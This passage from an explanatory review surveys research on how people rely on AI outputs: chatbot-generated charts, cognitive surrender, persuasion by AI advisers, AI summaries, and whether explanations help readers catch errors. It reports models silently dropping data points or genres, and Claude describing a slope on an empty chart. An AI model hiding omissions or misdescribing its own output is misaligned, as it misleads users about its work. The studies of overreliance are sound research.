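The difference in design flaws could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.26 to +0.78), but the kinds of failure differed. People who specified a design sometimes asked for something unworkable, such as a separate colour for each of 700 data points, and ChatGPT often tried to do it. When people left the decisions open, ChatGPT made them, and its choices varied between sessions.

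The researchers present these differences only as associations. Unusable charts may have led people to take control, rather than the reverse, because a person who receives a baffling chart is likely to question it, and questioning the output is one of the behaviors that put a session in the Decision-maker group. Longer sessions also gave ChatGPT more chances to fail.

The study also had no control group, so it can't show whether the same people would have made better charts with a spreadsheet or checked a human analyst's work more carefully. The participants were few and young, and had nothing at stake in the imaginary investor's decision. The researchers settled disagreements about the charts by discussion and didn't report how often their separate judgements matched.

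The researchers also gave the 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither produced an unusable chart, while ChatGPT had produced four from the same requests, and their charts had fewer design flaws. But both models still hid choices, with Gemini leaving some film genres out of an analysis without explanation and Claude frequently dropping data points without disclosing this. The researchers didn't continue these conversations, so the comparison doesn't cover follow-up requests, which preceded most of ChatGPT's unusable charts.

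### A chart and its explanation share their mistakes

When a chatbot writes that film budgets rose and displays a rising line, it usually produces the sentence and the line from the same processed data. An error in that data can therefore affect both, so the line may look like proof of a false claim. For example, the chatbot may have added up budgets that it should have averaged, or extracted a wrong value from a document.

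How much the chart should increase a reader's confidence depends on a ratio:

probability of a matching chart if the claim is true ÷ probability of a matching chart if the claim is false

A chart is good evidence for a claim if it is much more likely to match the claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the model makes a mistake while processing the data, then draws the chart and writes the claim from the result. The chart will match the claim almost every time, whether or not the claim is true, so seeing the chart should not make the reader more confident.

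A user who looks at the chart can still catch a different kind of mistake, where the text misdescribes it. In one of the replayed requests, Claude wrote of "the strong downward slope you see" beside an empty chart. Both OpenAI and Asadi and colleagues found that models make similar claims about images that nobody has supplied, but here the user can see that the chart is empty.

A chart may also hide a problem that is plain in the data. McNutt and colleagues drew the same bar chart from four sets of sales figures. Product Y outsold product X in all four, but the difference came from a single extreme value in one set and from what may have been a duplicate entry in another. A third set had very few sales to average.

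Better evidence has to come from a separate check of the original data. For the film chart, a user could open the file, count the films in one year and add up their budgets. If the budgets of six films add up to $180 million and the chart shows the same figure, the user has learned that the line shows the total budget. Asking the same chatbot whether its chart is right is a weaker check, because the chatbot may reuse the table that contains the mistake.

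### Why people like generated interfaces

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that answers a question by building a custom web page. Asked to explain fractals, which are shapes that repeat their pattern at smaller scales, it made a page with sliders for building them step by step and a calculator for their dimension. A student can adjust a number and watch the shape change, which may teach more than a paragraph would.

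The researchers took 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, excluded eight and showed each pair of results to two raters.

| Compared with | Raters preferred the generated page | Raters preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| A chatbot's usual formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| The top Google search result | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| A page made by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% |

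On a separate set of questions that asked for information, raters preferred the generated page to formatted text 90.5% of the time. The raters saw finished pages, so their ratings don't reflect the wait, which was often a minute or two. Still, the preference is strong, and *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) also found that people preferred generated interfaces to ordinary chat.

Neither result measures accuracy. Leviathan and colleagues report that "output errors" fell to 0% with newer models, but the errors they describe are faults in the page's code, such as broken JavaScript. A calculator with the wrong formula would pass that test, and a rater who didn't work out the answer separately could prefer it to correct text. Most research on generated interfaces doesn't measure accuracy either. According to *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), it usually reports whether the code works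 or what a few people thought of the result.

Controls can also make a page seem easier to check than it is. Suppose a model builds a savings calculator with a slider for the starting sum, and its code assumes a 7% annual return that the page doesn't show. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $76,000 at that rate, but to only about $32,000 at 4%. A user can try every starting sum on the slider without discovering that the result depends on an assumed rate.

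### What dashboard professionals report

In *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who build dashboards for a living, in 14 countries, between November 2025 and August 2026. All of them used LLMs in some form, and seven reported that AI-generated charts and dashboards look convincing but are hard to verify.

One consultant recalled a mock-up in which the model had put a wrong performance figure into the page instead of calculating it from the data. Another chart looked correct, but its months were in alphabetical order, with April first and September last, so any trend in the line was meaningless. A professor in China praised the style of AI-generated charts but said "data fidelity is a big issue".

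The interviews can't show how common such errors are. The researchers counted what people raised without being asked directly, so more than seven may have had the same experience. Some of the experts also sell dashboards or advise on them, which could affect their view of a tool that does part of their job.

Several people said that LLMs improved their work or let them attempt more, but didn't save them time. Some of the effort had moved into checking, because a model can produce many designs and somebody has to evaluate them. An expert who knows what a sales chart should look like may notice that the months are in alphabetical order. Others may not know what to look for, even in something they made. A professor in India said that students now build more complete applications than in previous years but struggle to explain them.

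## When readers stop thinking for themselves

Students who can't explain an application they built with a chatbot have let the chatbot do some of their thinking. This isn't always a mistake, since people rely on calculators, doctors and colleagues every day, usually with good results. To explain missed errors, researchers need to distinguish sensible reliance from the kind that lets mistakes through.

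### Four ways to rely on an answer

Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender differ in whether the person still judges the result. Two more concepts are needed to cover most cases:

- Justified deference means accepting an answer without checking it, with good reason to think that its source is more reliable on the question than oneself.
- Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Psychologists were studying it in the 1990s, long before LLMs.

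The idea of surrender comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They add AI, as a System 3 outside the brain, to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They distinguish surrender, in which a person accepts the AI's output without deliberating, from offloading, in which the person's own reasoning stays active and uses the output.

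Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, since it may be reasonable to let a statistically better system decide. Surrender describes only what a person does, so it can also be justified deference if the person has good grounds for it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that surrender can also be intentional.

Someone who multiplies 38 by 52 on a calculator is offloading if they still judge the answer, for example by noticing that 19,760 is far too large and realising that they typed 380. If they make no estimate, they are deferring to the calculator, which is reasonable because calculators almost never get a calculation wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts calculator use with surrender. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the person to decide how to structure the problem, whereas an LLM can take over the reasoning.

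A patient usually can't check a diagnosis but has good grounds for accepting it, because doctors train for years and answer for their mistakes. But a patient who knows they are allergic to penicillin isn't justified in accepting a prescription for it without mentioning the allergy, because they have evidence that the doctor lacks.

Someone who reads a translation from a language they don't know can't check most of it against the original. "Surrender" would be an odd word for relying on it, since they have no reasoning of their own for the translation to replace. Whether that reliance is justified depends on the translator's record and on what is at stake. An unchecked translation is fine for a menu but risky for a lease, where the reader could at least compare the names, dates and sums.

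The hardest case to classify is a manager who skims an AI-written safety report and signs it. If the manager could have judged the figures and didn't, this is surrender, and colleagues will take the signature to mean that somebody checked. If an engineer had already reviewed the report, signing it after a skim could be justified deference to the engineer. If the engineer had disputed a figure and the manager kept the AI's version without good reason, automation bias would be the better name. Someone who saw only the signature couldn't tell which had happened.

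### Shaw and Nave's three experiments

Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

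Some people had access to a GPT-4o chatbot, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| First experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
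| Puzzles on which people opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (the abstract gives 15). People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

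In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong.

People followed 72.3% of wrong answers with the time limit and 74.6% without it, so hurrying didn't clearly make them more willing to accept wrong answers. The main change was that people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one less often under the time limit. This may be partly because the researchers marked a puzzle as wrong if time ran out.

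In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. But their accuracy was still only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped.

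The third experiment also measured confidence on each puzzle. Confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them catch more errors.

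### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

People accepted 79.8% of the wrong answers in the study's first experiment and 73.2% across all three experiments, which included people encouraged with money and feedback. The figure therefore appears as either 80% or 73% in reports of the study. Across all three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time.

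Both percentages cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, they opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot would be wrong, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

Nor do the figures measure how often the chatbot changed somebody's answer. It gave the wrong answer that people find tempting anyway, and those without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong by themselves. A rough estimate of its effect is possible if it influenced only people who opened the chat:

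14.3 points ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

Consulting the chatbot when it was wrong reduced accuracy by about 27 points. People accepted its wrong answer about 80% of the time, but in about two-thirds of those cases they would probably have been wrong without it.

### Is surrender a distinct and harmful state?

The case for treating surrender as a distinct and harmful state runs as follows:

1. People who consult a chatbot usually adopt its answer, whether it is right or wrong.
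2. They adopt it without evaluating it.
3. Their accuracy therefore rises and falls with the chatbot's.
4. Their confidence rises even when the answer is wrong, so they have no sense that they should check.
5. The older concepts don't describe this. Offloading leaves the person's judgement in place, and automation bias refers to specific errors with automated tools.
6. Surrender is therefore a distinct state, and it does harm when the AI is wrong.

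Shaw and Nave make most of these claims, although they say their theory isn't a warning about AI's dangers. Their data support the first claim and the link between people's accuracy and the chatbot's. The fourth claim is mostly right, but confidence was still somewhat related to accuracy. In the third experiment, each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

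The second premise is the weakest. Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers and counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender and every successful correction as offloading. But someone who accepted a wrong answer might have read the chatbot's rationale, thought about it and found it convincing, which is not the same as having stopped thinking. When the chatbot is right, we also can't tell from the answers whether people accepted its answer carefully or carelessly.

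Another set of experiments suggests that people do respond to what an AI says. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An adviser then discussed five of the questions with them, arguing for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

In one experiment, an LLM tried to persuade people of the wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. It changed their answers 42% of the time in conversation, but only 17% of the time when it just stated that the wrong answer was correct. This suggests that people weren't simply adopting whatever the AI told them, since the bare statement should then have worked about as well.

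On earlier questions in that experiment, where people got no feedback, the LLM persuaded them in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and in 48% when it argued for a falsehood. True statements given without arguments had no such advantage over false ones. So people were evaluating the arguments to some extent, but not well enough to resist many of the false ones.

The fifth premise depends on definition as much as evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between surrender and offloading. But Shaw and Nave's experiments can't separate surrender from automation bias, because people would be expected to follow wrong advice in either case.

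### Do people defer to everyone?

Jones and colleagues tested whether people defer more to AI than to other people. They gave each participant either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser. Participants didn't know in advance which they had, although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a human. On the last question, when the adviser argued for a falsehood, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and humans 33%.

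People in this experiment deferred to other people, but they deferred more to the AI. This shows that a chatbot can get people to agree with false answers more often than an ordinary person can. But the human advisers had no special expertise and wrote much shorter messages, so the result doesn't show that people defer more to AI simply because it is AI. A teacher or a doctor might have done as well as GPT-5.

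Another objection is that a chatbot wrong half the time is unlike real ones. Participants had good reason to expect GPT-4o to solve short puzzles, and in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments nobody told them which of its answers were wrong. Trusting the chatbot may have been a sensible rule that the experiments were designed to make fail.

Jones and colleagues' results help explain why people didn't adjust. In the experiment where people were confident in their correct answers, the LLM had argued either for the right answer on all four earlier questions or for the wrong one every time. The table shows how often it then talked people out of the correct answer on the fifth.

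| | Right on the first four | Wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| People got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to discount an unreliable adviser when they got feedback, but without feedback the adviser's record made no significant difference. Even feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure of an answer. In another of the experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the last question, and 61% of the time they switched to the answer given by an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row. Many of them might have switched anyway, since the researchers put the average rate expected by chance at 40%.

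Real chatbots are wrong less often on questions like these, so accepting everything they say would do less damage. But users of real chatbots, who rarely find out promptly which answers were wrong, may also not notice when a chatbot is unreliable on a particular subject.

It also isn't clear how much people would defer to a chatbot that is usually right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate. But the study used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, and the researchers say nobody has tested whether a usually correct AI would have the same effect.

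### When checking beats acceptance

The strongest objection is that it's rational to defer to a better judge. Shaw and Nave's own figures support this, since the chatbot was right about half the time and most groups were right less often without it.

| Group | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with it available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
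| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The right-hand column combines the puzzles the chatbot got right with those it got wrong. In four of the five groups, people were more accurate overall with the chatbot's help, even though it was wrong half the time. It didn't help the fifth group, who received money and feedback and were already more accurate than the chatbot.

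The accuracy formula shows when checking an AI's answers is worth it. Recall that a is how often the AI is right, A is how often the person agrees when it's right, and R is how often the person finds the right answer when it's wrong. Someone who accepts everything has an accuracy of a. Someone who checks gains (1 − a) × R by correcting errors but loses a × (1 − A) by rejecting right answers. Checking therefore improves accuracy only if

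(1 − a) × R > a × (1 − A)

Suppose a person has A = 0.95 and R = 0.4.

| AI is right | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected per 1,000 | Accuracy with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 30 | 73.0% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |

Checking adds 13 percentage points when the AI is right 60% of the time, but it slightly reduces accuracy when the AI is right 90% of the time. The two effects cancel out at

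a = R ÷ (R + 1 − A) = 0.4 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.89

Checking good models can still be worthwhile, because A and R depend on how people check. Rereading an answer and trusting one's instinct might give figures like those above. Opening the source document might give A = 0.99 and R = 0.9, and checking would then improve accuracy unless the AI is already right more than about 99% of the time.

A person can also choose what to check. Suppose four fifths of questions are routine, and an AI gets 97.5% of those right and 60% of the harder ones, or 90% overall. With A = 0.95 and R = 0.4, the person would reach 89.5% accuracy by checking everything, 90% by checking nothing, and 92.6% by checking only the harder fifth. But the person has to know where the AI is weak, which Jones and colleagues' participants couldn't learn without feedback.

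The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a missed error does twice as much harm as a rejected right answer, correcting the 40 errors at 90% outweighs losing the 45 right answers, and checking is worthwhile again. A pharmacist should therefore check an answer about a dose, even if a quiz player could reasonably accept an equally reliable answer without checking.

### The cost of checking

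Checking also takes time and effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this cost, often without realising it, against the benefit of a right answer. On this account, overreliance is a choice that responds to circumstances and not an unavoidable bias. Combined with the formula above, it predicts that people will check when

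gain in accuracy × value of a right answer > cost of checking

A check that raises accuracy by 13 percentage points is worth 6.5 cents if a right answer pays 50 cents. Few people would spend a minute on the same check if a right answer paid one cent, because it would then be worth only about a tenth of a cent.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more of its errors in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily find the exit themselves.

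Other people also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where following the line was much easier than finding the way out. Written directions, which took more effort to follow, led to more overreliance than the highlighted route did.

In another experiment, 114 people could earn either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more. The researchers also let people give up part of their pay to see the route, and people gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the theory predicts.

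These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect checking, but solving a maze is unlike judging a summary. Anyone who follows the line through a maze can see where it crosses a wall, whereas a summary that leaves out a drug's side effect shows no similar sign of the error. The stakes were also low, and the explanations showed the AI's route exactly, while an LLM's explanation may not show exactly how it reached its answer.

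Later results mostly fit the theory. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more than twice as many wrong answers when they received money and feedback, though they still accepted most of the wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* also concluded that the stakes help determine whether advice replaces people's judgement or only informs it.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified an LLM's answers, and 51% said they did so selectively. For example, one checked facts for a university essay, and others didn't check trivia. The usual reason for not verifying seemed to be a lack of expertise, which makes checking harder.

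What people say about checking is weak evidence of what they do. For example, the novices in Lee and colleagues' chart study hardly ever tried to verify the data.

### Influence that readers don't recognise

Readers can't weigh the risk of relying on an AI summary if they don't realise that it has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 278 people to imagine buying a friend four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading four of those reviews. In half the design, the reviews came before the summary.

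The summaries were Amazon's own or versions that the researchers had rewritten to say the opposite. For example, one version of the camera summary praised the autofocus as fast, and the other criticized it as slow. A summary moved people's opinion of the product in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if they saw it before the reviews, but by about 0.4 points if they saw it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence whichever came first, and when the two sources conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

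People also ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." People ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27–28% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimated the summary's influence.

This conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the researchers asked people which source was helpful, not which had changed their minds. Someone could find the reviews more helpful and still know that the summary had swayed them. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and their reversed summaries were more one-sided than real ones tend to be.

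The effect of placement also appears in search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages about debated health topics. Compared with pages that had no summary, AI summaries shifted attitudes towards the view they presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but placement made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

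Amazon and Google usually place AI summaries above the reviews or search results, which is where summaries influenced opinions most in these experiments. The reviews could still correct a misleading summary, but only for shoppers who read them.

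## Whether explanations help readers notice errors

An explanation comes with the answer, unlike customer reviews or search results, so readers can check it straight away. Researchers disagree about whether readers actually do so.

A model calculated that a 20-metre bridge was 40 metres high by multiplying a falling stone's final speed by the time it took to fall. One hypothesis is that seeing this explanation helps readers notice the mistake. If they saw only "40 metres", they would have nothing to check, but with the explanation they could notice that the stone wasn't moving at its final speed all the way down. The rival hypothesis is that readers find the reasoning plausible and become surer of the wrong height.

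### What each hypothesis predicts

Both hypotheses predict that explanations will raise A, the share of right answers that people accept, but they differ on W, the share of wrong answers that people accept. If explanations expose flaws, W should fall. If explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, W should rise along with A.

Several experiments ask people to choose between two options and use an AI that is right half the time. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer then gets the right one, so R = 1 − W and the accuracy formula becomes

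accuracy = 50% + (A − W) ÷ 2

Suppose an AI is right half the time, and people accept 70% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They then judge its answers correctly 55% of the time. If an explanation raised both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, their accuracy would still be 55%, even though they would now accept 75% of the AI's answers.

### Evidence that explanations persuade

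In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

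| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right (A) | Agreed when it was wrong (W) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. This was because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers were more plausible.

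Averaged over answers with and without links, explanations raised agreement with Theta by about 9 points when it was right and 7 when it was wrong, which is close to what the persuasion hypothesis predicts. Links raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8, which is the effect the exposure hypothesis predicts for explanations.

People also thought Theta justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones. When its explanations had no links, they rated the justification 5.51 on a seven-point scale for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones. Explanations also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it gave an explanation.

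Explanations may increase reliance on wrong predictions even when people get feedback. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 320 people judged either whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a set amount. After every case, they learned whether they had been right. GPT-4o supplied predictions, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

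The explanations written to be extremely persuasive, with exaggerated language, seemed to win less agreement than the neutral ones. A plain, reasonable tone may therefore be riskier than an overtly persuasive one.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. According to the HBS AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts, and the innovations were entries to a global health competition. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each innovation, and a third saw both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Evaluators who saw reasons followed the recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

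The extra compliance was greatest when the AI recommended rejection. According to the 2025 abstract, explanations may cause people to reject more promising, unconventional ideas. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a stronger finding from a newer version of the research, that explanations were "substantially increasing false negatives". False negatives here are ideas that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. Wright gives no figure for the increase, and the panel's opinion doesn't prove that a rejected idea would have worked.

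### Arguments for and against

The explanations in these studies supported the AI's answer, but a model can also give reasons against it. In the bridge problem, a reason to doubt 40 metres would be that the stone starts at rest, so its average speed is only 10 metres per second. Even a reader who couldn't have solved the problem would then know which step to check.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this approach with maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who knew the basics of these subjects but would have struggled to solve the problems, and assigned 25 of them to each of five groups. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were correct, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

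| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (A) | Accepted wrong answers (W) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper also reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

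W = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the answer alone, this calculation gives about 53% (60.9% × 0.467 ÷ 0.533), slightly below the printed 54.2%. It gives 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for arguments on both sides. People accepted wrong answers most often when they read only an argument in favour, and least often when they read arguments on both sides.

Yet "false trust" was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so here

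false trust = W ÷ (A + W)

False trust is 54.2 ÷ 114.6, or 47.3%, for the answer alone and 58.0 ÷ 132.0, or 43.9%, for the one-sided explanation. It fell because the explanation raised W by about 4 points but A by about 14, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers people approved. False trust is useful for judging how far to rely on another person's approval of an answer, but W is the better measure of how many errors get through.

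The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Its figures only partly support this. People who saw a full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Their accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of people who saw arguments on both sides.

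Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding both arguments would run from a 21-point fall in W to a 7-point rise. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably greater because each person made several judgements, and the main text reports no significance tests. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger trial.

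A designer who relied on people's opinions of the explanations would have chosen the wrong one. People called the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for arguments on both sides. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers mostly improve explanations by training models on such preferences, although an earlier study found that trust and preference didn't predict how well people performed.

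### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 80 university students. Besides the two groups described earlier, who saw the bare answer or the AI's probabilities, one group read explanations by experts and another read explanations by ChatGPT-5.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right (A) | Recovered when it was wrong (R) | Accuracy |
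|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the LLM's explanations, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. They were the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

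Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers, so one group corrected 38 of 80 and the other corrected 22. This is a large difference for a small study, and the accuracy gain is larger. But the paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake. The participants were science and engineering students, who may follow a logical argument more easily than most people.

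Explanations didn't help when the same researchers gave people visual puzzles, in which they had to choose the picture that completed a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap marking the parts of the images that had influenced a different model.

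| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Reading the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they read the explanation, so it hadn't helped them find the error.

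A second experiment with visual puzzles divided 100 students into five groups. Those who read an LLM's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw another model's probabilities. The difference between the groups that had AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the result only suggests that the explanations did harm.

Cohen and colleagues think the type of task may matter. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, whereas a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. But the experiments also used different models, and Claude's explanations may have been worse than ChatGPT-5's. Claude had solved only 10 of 16 puzzles in the first visual experiment, and for some puzzles the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were.

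The instructions to the models also differed. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options and showed people the unedited text. Readers therefore probably saw how the rejected options related to the argument, which is closer to seeing the case for and against each option than to seeing a defence of one answer. The experiment didn't separate the effect of these instructions from the effects of the other differences.

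### What a reader can check

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the reader can check at least one of its steps. Checking also has to be easier than doing the task alone, as it was in Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Working through the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people tended to accept the AI's decision. The LSAT explanations were much easier to use because each was a sentence or two about an argument already on the screen.

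Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people couldn't check. People couldn't check Marusich and colleagues' predictions either, because the outcomes could depend on facts nobody had provided. For example, GPT-4o might predict that a 17-year-old who studies regularly and has missed only two classes will pass. Every statement in its explanation may be true, and the student may still have failed.

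The idea-screening study shows a similar contrast within one task. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account of the study, reports that evaluators who saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria than those who saw recommendations alone. There was no significant difference on objective criteria, which are easier to check against the application. Mouse tracking also showed that evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode its recommendations more often, especially among those who saw its reasons. The reasons may have helped people who examined them and misled those who didn't, although people who already doubted a recommendation may have examined it more closely.

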